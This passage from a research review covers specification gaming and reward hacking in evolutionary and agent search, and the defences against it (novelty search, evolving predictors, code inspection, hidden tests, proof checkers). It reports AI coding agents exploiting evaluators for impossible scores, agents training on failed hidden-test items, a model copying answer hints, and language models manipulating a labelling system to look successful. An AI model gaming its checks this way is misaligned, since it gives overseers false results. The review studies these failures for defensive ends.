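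Manheim and Garrabrant call a general version of this failure metric manipulation, and compare it to a teacher who changes students' grades without teaching them anything. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue that the strong form of Goodhart's law may apply to essentially any algorithm that modifies the complex environment it operates in.

Candidates can sometimes influence how an evaluator measures them even when the score has nothing to do with prediction. Cheney and colleagues evolved soft-bodied robots in a simulator that saved computation by taking longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells. With such long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision, and the force that corrected this error pushed them upwards. The robots used this extra energy to vibrate across the floor. To prevent this, the researchers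 set a larger minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time steps.

Unlike those robots, which needed a flaw in the simulator, an agent with a camera can make its inputs predictable through ordinary behaviour, such as turning towards a wall. Skalse and colleagues note that a reward function could in principle rule out tampering if its inputs include the effects of the tampering. A reward based only on prediction error cannot do this, because it doesn't distinguish an easy input from a well-understood one.

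### Reasons to expect less gaming

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking, and they call their own definition "arguably too strict". The theorem on unhackable proxies requires only one badly ranked pair among all possible policies, however small the difference and however unlikely a search is to find it. It also counts pairs in which the proxy undervalues an excellent policy. In their example, a dishwashing robot's reward would not reflect the value of solving climate change instead, but the robot is very unlikely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes.

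Laidlaw and colleagues use a less strict definition, which starts with a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable only if optimising it produces a policy worse than the reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the proxies its method repairs are not hackable in this sense. This guarantee is weaker, because the optimised policy could still be far from the best one, but it is closer to what most designers need.

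Experiments also give mixed results. Skalse and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues that optimised deliberately flawed proxies in nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Published anecdotes probably overstate how common gaming is, and deliberate exploits were rare even in SpecBench.

Limited optimisation is probably the main reason imperfect proxies often work. In the loophole example, a search of 100 candidates was nearly always safe. But success with a short search is weak evidence that a longer one will be safe. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, but then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

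## Which design choices have reduced trivial solutions?

Several of the fixes described so far suit only one kind of score. Rewarding learning progress helps against noise, counting the decompressor's size stops entrants from hiding data in it, and stop-gradients and variance penalties keep a model's features from becoming constant. Other fixes work whatever the score measures. Designers can select for something else, update the evaluator during the search, check candidates before they reproduce, make shortcuts unreliable, or do without a score.

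### Selecting for novelty

A score can mislead a search even when the software has no bugs. Suppose a robot's fitness depends on how close it ends up to the goal of a maze. A robot that drives into a dead end just behind the goal scores well. To reach the goal it would have to turn back, which lowers its score at first, so selection removes the robots that try it.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, ignored the goal and rewarded robots for behaving differently from earlier ones. Their method, novelty search, scores each robot by the average distance from where it ends up to the nearest few endpoints, drawn from the current population and an archive of past endpoints that were unusual when they appeared. A robot whose three nearest neighbours are 2, 3 and 4 cells away scores 3, while one that finds an empty corridor, with neighbours 20, 22 and 24 cells away, scores 22.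 As more robots reach the corridor, the reward for going there falls.

Novelty search did significantly better than an ordinary fitness function at solving mazes and at two-legged walking. In *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)*, Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz (2019) repeated the maze comparison with simpler robots, running each method 500 times on two mazes.

| What the search rewarded | Successes, easier maze | Successes, harder maze |
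|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing (random search) | 9 | 0 |
| Novelty | 322 | 10 |
| Closeness and novelty, in fixed equal parts | 307 | 17 |
| Closeness and novelty, in proportions that also evolved | 328 | 17 |

Rewarding closeness to the goal worked worse than drawing robots at random. Other groups have also found that rewarding closeness can work poorly. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), novelty search solved a hard maze in 93 of 100 runs, while a search that rewarded closeness never solved a very hard one. Novelty search's advantage depends on how misleading the closeness score is. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) reports that a search that rewarded closeness solved a medium maze in all 50 runs, though more slowly, but never solved either of two harder mazes.

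Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) warn in *OMNI* that an agent could satisfy a novelty measure with many solutions that differ only superficially. Sipper and colleagues' maze experiments limited this because only a robot's final cell counted, and the mazes had at most 10,000 cells. If the measure had compared all 300 steps of each robot's path, a robot could have kept earning novelty by moving in new ways within the same room. Hintze's walking agents, which gained points by avoiding crowded squares, did something similar.

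Novelty search can also reward software faults. For example, it would favour a simulated body that lands somewhere new because a collision error threw it across the room. The designer doesn't have to measure progress towards the goal, but still has to choose which differences in behaviour count as novel.

### Keeping many winners

In an ordinary search, one exploit can take over the whole population. Quality-diversity methods limit this by making candidates compete only with others that behave similarly. One such method, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best candidate found in each. The search that found the elbow-walking gait used MAP-Elites with a cell for each pattern of foot contact.

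Krčah's jumping creatures show how quality diversity might help. If the cells had been ranges of body height, pole-vaulters would have won the tall cells, but the short creatures that really jumped would have survived in theirs, where an experimenter could have found them. The score would still have been wrong, and an exploit available at every height could have won every cell. The maze experiments above did not test quality diversity as a defence against gaming, so the case for it rests on this kind of argument.

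A minimal criterion instead weakens selection for high scores. Every candidate that passes a threshold may reproduce, and a higher score brings no further advantage. In the earlier example, where one candidate in 10,000 exploits a loophole, a search that breeds only from the top scorer among a million candidates will choose an exploit. If it breeds from every candidate that scores above 2, about 79,000 ordinary candidates pass along with roughly 100 exploits, so only about one parent in 800 is an exploit. However, the ordinary parents have an average true quality of only about 1.3, while the top scorer would have averaged about 3.4 without the loophole.

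In two maze experiments, novelty search with a minimal criterion found solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or a fitness function. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) evolved mazes and agents together. An agent could reproduce if it solved a maze, and a maze could reproduce if an agent solved it. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and agents that solved them. But the rule alone does not favour difficult mazes, so it does not protect against trivial solutions such as a population of easy mazes.

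### Asking a model what people find interesting

Even an agent rewarded for learning can keep learning trivial variations of a task indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues give the example of arranging silverware in slightly different ways. Their method, OMNI, uses a language model to predict which tasks a person would find worth learning next, given what the agent can already do.

The researchers tested the filter in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent could practise 15 tasks they considered interesting, such as collecting wood, and 90 they considered boring, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood. Another 1,023 tasks were impossible. The program chose tasks on which the agent was making progress, then cut the weight of any task the language model labelled boring to a thousandth of its original value. If the agent were progressing equally on all 105 possible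 tasks, the boring ones would take up 86% of its practice without the filter and 0.6% with it.

| How the program chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | All tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| Learning progress and the language model's filter | 14 | 82 |

These are medians over ten runs. In a second game with 1,364 tasks, the filter also raised the number learned from 4 to 8. The Crafter result is strong, but the researchers had decided which tasks were boring, so the test shows that a language model can recognise a fairly obvious distinction that its users have in mind. It doesn't show whether the model can do the harder task of recognising a promising new direction that nobody has labelled.

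OMNI is also difficult to game because the agent was rewarded for completing tasks, and no part of the system was trained to satisfy the filter. This has little to do with the language model's judgement. Zhang and colleagues expect the filter to fail if a task generator is trained to satisfy it, and suggest updating the filter with human feedback.

A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), gives language models more of the work. They invent tasks, write the simulated worlds and reward functions, and discard tasks too similar to earlier ones. Removing the models' judgements of which tasks were interesting made the tasks less varied and reduced the number that were new, solved and interesting. A language model also decided what was interesting for that count, so the result partly reflects agreement between similar judges.

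Language models also wrote the code that decided whether an agent had completed a task. In a study with 50 people, the code's results matched their judgments 72.7% of the time. Faldor and colleagues kept this code separate from the reward function, so agents did not learn to satisfy it directly. Errors still matter because the system builds new tasks on those it has classified as mastered.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes and a sequel to the one by Lehman and colleagues, gives reasons for caution about such judges. It concludes that large pretrained models have not removed the old failures and can make them worse, and it cites a case in which language models manipulated a labelling system to appear more successful.

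### Updating the evaluator during the search

If an evaluator stays fixed, a search has unlimited time to find its errors. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Janus* with green fluorescent protein, which biologists use as a glowing marker. They trained a proxy to predict the brightness of variants close to the natural protein, then ran a search over more distant ones. As the search moved away from the training data, the proxy's scores rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

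They did not repeat the protein search with a changing evaluator, so this example shows the problem but does not test their remedy. They tested the remedy on five other design tasks, including charging a battery quickly and managing queues on a computer network.

In Janus, a language model writes both the candidate designs and the programs that predict how good they are. The search then repeats these steps:

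1. The current predictors score new candidates.
2. A few candidates go on to a slower, more accurate evaluation. The system favours those with high predicted scores, but also picks some that are uncertain or unusual, and occasionally one that the predictors have not ranked.
3. Only candidates that pass this evaluation can become parents.
4. The results show which predictors picked good candidates. The system relies more on those predictors, adjusts their settings and asks the language model for improved versions.

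The third step matters most for preventing gaming, because a candidate that fools the predictors wastes one slow evaluation but leaves no descendants. The fourth step makes it harder to fool the predictors the same way again.

Liu and colleagues tested how much evolving the predictors helped on two tasks, running each version three times. On the network task, designs improved on the starting program by 6.0% when the predictors evolved and 5.2% when they did not. For a device that sends two colours of light to different outputs, the improvements were 656% and 430%. The evolved predictors were also much better at ranking unseen candidates.

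Across all five tasks, Janus nearly matched a search without predictors while using 59% fewer slow evaluations on average. This is a gain in efficiency, not a reduction in gaming, because the other search sent every candidate to the slow evaluator and had no predictor to exploit. Results also depended on the language model. With a weaker one, Janus was behind for much of the battery task but finished ahead.

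The method needs an evaluation that everyone trusts. In these experiments, the trusted evaluations were simulations, and the battery score came from a formula that predicts a battery's lifetime from its early wear. A search could still exploit errors in the simulations or the formula. For curiosity or intelligence, researchers have no trusted evaluation to correct the predictors.

SAFE, the method in the last row of the maze table, had to face this difficulty. Sipper and colleagues evolved a population of scoring rules alongside the robots. Each rule was a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, which set the weights of closeness and novelty:

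score = a × (1 / distance to goal) + b × novelty

One method for scoring robots first favoured rules whose scores agreed with closeness to the goal. This brought back the dead ends, because closeness was the misleading measure the rules were meant to replace. The method was then changed to favour rules that differed from other rules, and to give each robot the highest score that any rule assigned it.

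SAFE solved the mazes about as often as novelty search, and a fixed equal mix did about as well as SAFE. The scoring formula may explain both results. Neither term can be negative, so the highest score always comes from a rule with large values of a and b, and the evolving rules act much like a single fixed one. Novelty probably dominates that rule, because a robot 20 cells from the goal gets at most 0.05 points for closeness but several points if its nearest neighbours are several cells away. The experiment supports adding novelty to the score but gives little reason to evolve the scoring rule.

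### Inspecting candidates before they reproduce

AlphaEvolve's critique agent looks for loopholes before a search begins. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that inspects every candidate during the search. After the evaluator scores a program, a separate agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper does not let suspected exploits become parents.

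The test problem was to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a unit square and maximize the sum of their radii. The best human result was 2.634. No valid arrangement can score above 2.88, because the circles' combined area cannot exceed that of the square. Programs by the stronger of two language models received scores above ten billion without inspection, but no impossible score was accepted with it.

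The table gives results from two runs in each condition. For the runs without inspection, Ishibashi and colleagues removed any score above 3 before reporting the best remaining score.

| Model writing the programs | Could consult past attempts | Programs flagged | Best score with inspection | Best score without inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
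| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that inspection improved the stronger model's results, but these scores were tied in one comparison and slightly worse with inspection in the other. Inspection used part of a fixed budget, so the search produced fewer programs. On this problem, discarding scores above 3 worked at least as well as inspection. It would work less well than inspection on a problem with no known limit, or against an exploit that produced a false but believable score such as 2.64.

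They also conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. Their results fit that claim, but they compared only two models. They do not report how many flagged programs were honest or how many exploits the inspector missed. The inspector was the weaker model, so it may have missed subtler tricks by the stronger one. False alarms are also a concern, since separate reviewers sometimes rejected genuine solutions in the experiments on exploits that spread between agents.

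### Hidden tests and exact checks

A hidden test that removes a shortcut can reveal that a model depends on it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes models trained on mathematics problems that came with a hint giving the answer. One model learned to copy the hint and earned more reward than a model trained without hints, but it failed when tested with no hint or a wrong one.

Hidden tests lose their value if agents get detailed feedback from them. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), agents tried to improve other models and could see which test items those models had failed. The agents GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 often wrote training examples to cover the failed items and then reran the test, which accounted for 22 of their 24 recorded exploits. GPT models exploited the tests less often, mostly by repeating the same training with different random seeds and keeping the best result. A test is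 safest when the search cannot use it, but then it can only reveal exploits after selection has favoured them.

Some problems allow an exact check, so the score measures exactly what is claimed. Liu and colleagues give two examples from AlphaEvolve. A computer can confirm that a new procedure for multiplying matrices is correct in less than a thousandth of a second. It can confirm in about 0.6 seconds that 593 points in 11 dimensions are all far enough apart. By contrast, one realistic test of a design for controlling network congestion takes between 11 and 27 hours.

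Proof checkers extend exact checking to mathematical arguments. These programs accept a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so an agent gains nothing from a persuasive but faulty argument.

However, a proof checker does not check whether the statement is the one its author meant. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove something about every even number above 2 but types "every even prime above 2" by mistake. No such prime exists, so any claim about all of them is true and takes only a line or two to prove. A search rewarded for accepted proofs would find this proof quickly. Someone who understands the problem still has to read the statement, although it is usually far shorter than the proof. To use proof checking for curiosity or complexity, researchers would first need to agree on a formal definition.

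### Making shortcuts unreliable

Many exploits depend on an exact coincidence, such as two body parts meeting at a particular angle. Adding noise to a simulator makes such coincidences hard to repeat. Suppose normal walking scores 3 points, and an exploit scores 10 but only if a joint is within 0.01 of a certain position. If the simulator shifts the joint by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, the exploit works about 8% of the time. Over many trials it averages 0.8 points, so selection favours walking.

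In 1995 Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey evolved obstacle-avoiding and light-seeking controllers for a small two-wheeled robot in simulators with different amounts of noise, then ran them on the real robot. Its behaviour matched the simulation very well when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise. Experimenters therefore have to measure their robot's noise to choose the right amount, because more is not always better.

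Noise does not prevent exploits that work reliably. A tall tower scores well for height however noisy its sensors are. Randomised tests have the same limitation. They stopped simulated foragers from relying on the order of their food, but Ofria's organisms got around random inputs by performing tasks only some of the time.

### Survival without a score

Designers can also remove the explicit fitness function and let agents live or die in a simulated world. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025) describes populations of more than 60,000 agents that evolved this way. Each agent had a small neural network without memory. Agents needed water, energy and a material called biomass, and could copy themselves with mutations once they had collected enough. They died of thirst, hunger, old age or attacks.

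In one world, a beach separated the sea from dry land. Agents that could sense only their own condition and the square they stood on sometimes wandered ashore, could not find their way back and died. Their bodies left biomass on the land, where the others could not use it. In one typical run, the sea gradually ran out of biomass and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

Agents with a compass often did better. After about 150,000 steps of a similar run, some began travelling inland to collect the biomass and returning to the water. They had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population survived until the run ended at 2 million steps. In worlds of at least 256 × 256 squares, this behaviour evolved in every beach run with a compass. Smaller populations were more likely to die out before it evolved. Compass agents also sometimes died out around a lake or channel, where no single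 direction always leads back to water.

In another world, agents that could see nearby squares moved less and ate more than blind ones. The sighted agents attacked fairly rarely, but killed another agent in about 75% of attacks. Blind agents sometimes had similar success rates, apparently because they crowded together, so a high kill rate doesn't prove skilled hunting.

This approach does not rely on a proxy chosen by the designer, because nobody assigns points for travelling or hunting. Bejjani and colleagues measured both, but the measurements did not affect which agents reproduced. Selection would still favour agents that exploited a simulator bug, such as one that gave them energy from nothing.

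The approach also does not guarantee the behaviour a designer wants. Selection favours whatever helps agents survive, which could be travelling far for food or staying in a safe corner. The designer can influence the result only through the rules of the world, and may have to change them repeatedly to get a particular behaviour. That would reintroduce the designer's preferences, but more slowly. According to John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, the project aims to find out which conditions allow a behaviour to emerge, and its leader, Aaron Walsman, does not see it as a near-term way to engineer AI.

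### Strength of the evidence

The ratings in the table below describe the kind of evidence for each design choice, not the size of its benefit. A controlled comparison tested versions with and without the design choice, or with different amounts of it. A before-and-after report describes what happened when experimenters changed a system that candidates were already gaming.

| Design choice | Strength of evidence | Best result | Main weakness |
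|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | Controlled comparison | Solved mazes that a search for closeness never solved | Rewards superficial differences |
| Quality diversity | Argument only | Should confine an exploit to some cells | An exploit may work in every cell |
| Minimal criterion | Controlled comparison | More consistent success in two mazes | Trivial solutions may pass the threshold |
| Filtering tasks by human interest | Controlled comparison | 14 of 15 interesting tasks learned, compared with 9 | Likely to fail if a system learns to please the filter |
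| Evolving the scoring rule (SAFE) | Controlled comparison | No clear gain over a fixed mix | Needs a sound way to judge the rules |
| Updating predictors (Janus) | Controlled comparison | Better final designs on two tasks | Needs a trusted evaluation |
| Inspecting candidates (Vesper) | Controlled comparison | Kept out impossible scores but did not improve the best valid score | Unknown error rates |
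| Hidden tests | Controlled comparison, for detection only | Exposed a model that copied hints | Feedback lets agents train for the test |
| Exact checks and machine-checked proofs | Argument only | Rule out false claims about the stated problem | The statement may be wrong |
| Simulator noise | Controlled comparison | Behaviour carried over to a real robot | Reliable exploits survive |
| Randomised tests | Before-and-after report | Foragers stopped relying on the order of their food | Candidates may exploit chance |
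| No explicit fitness function | Argument only | Long-distance foraging evolved without a reward for it | Does not aim at any chosen goal |
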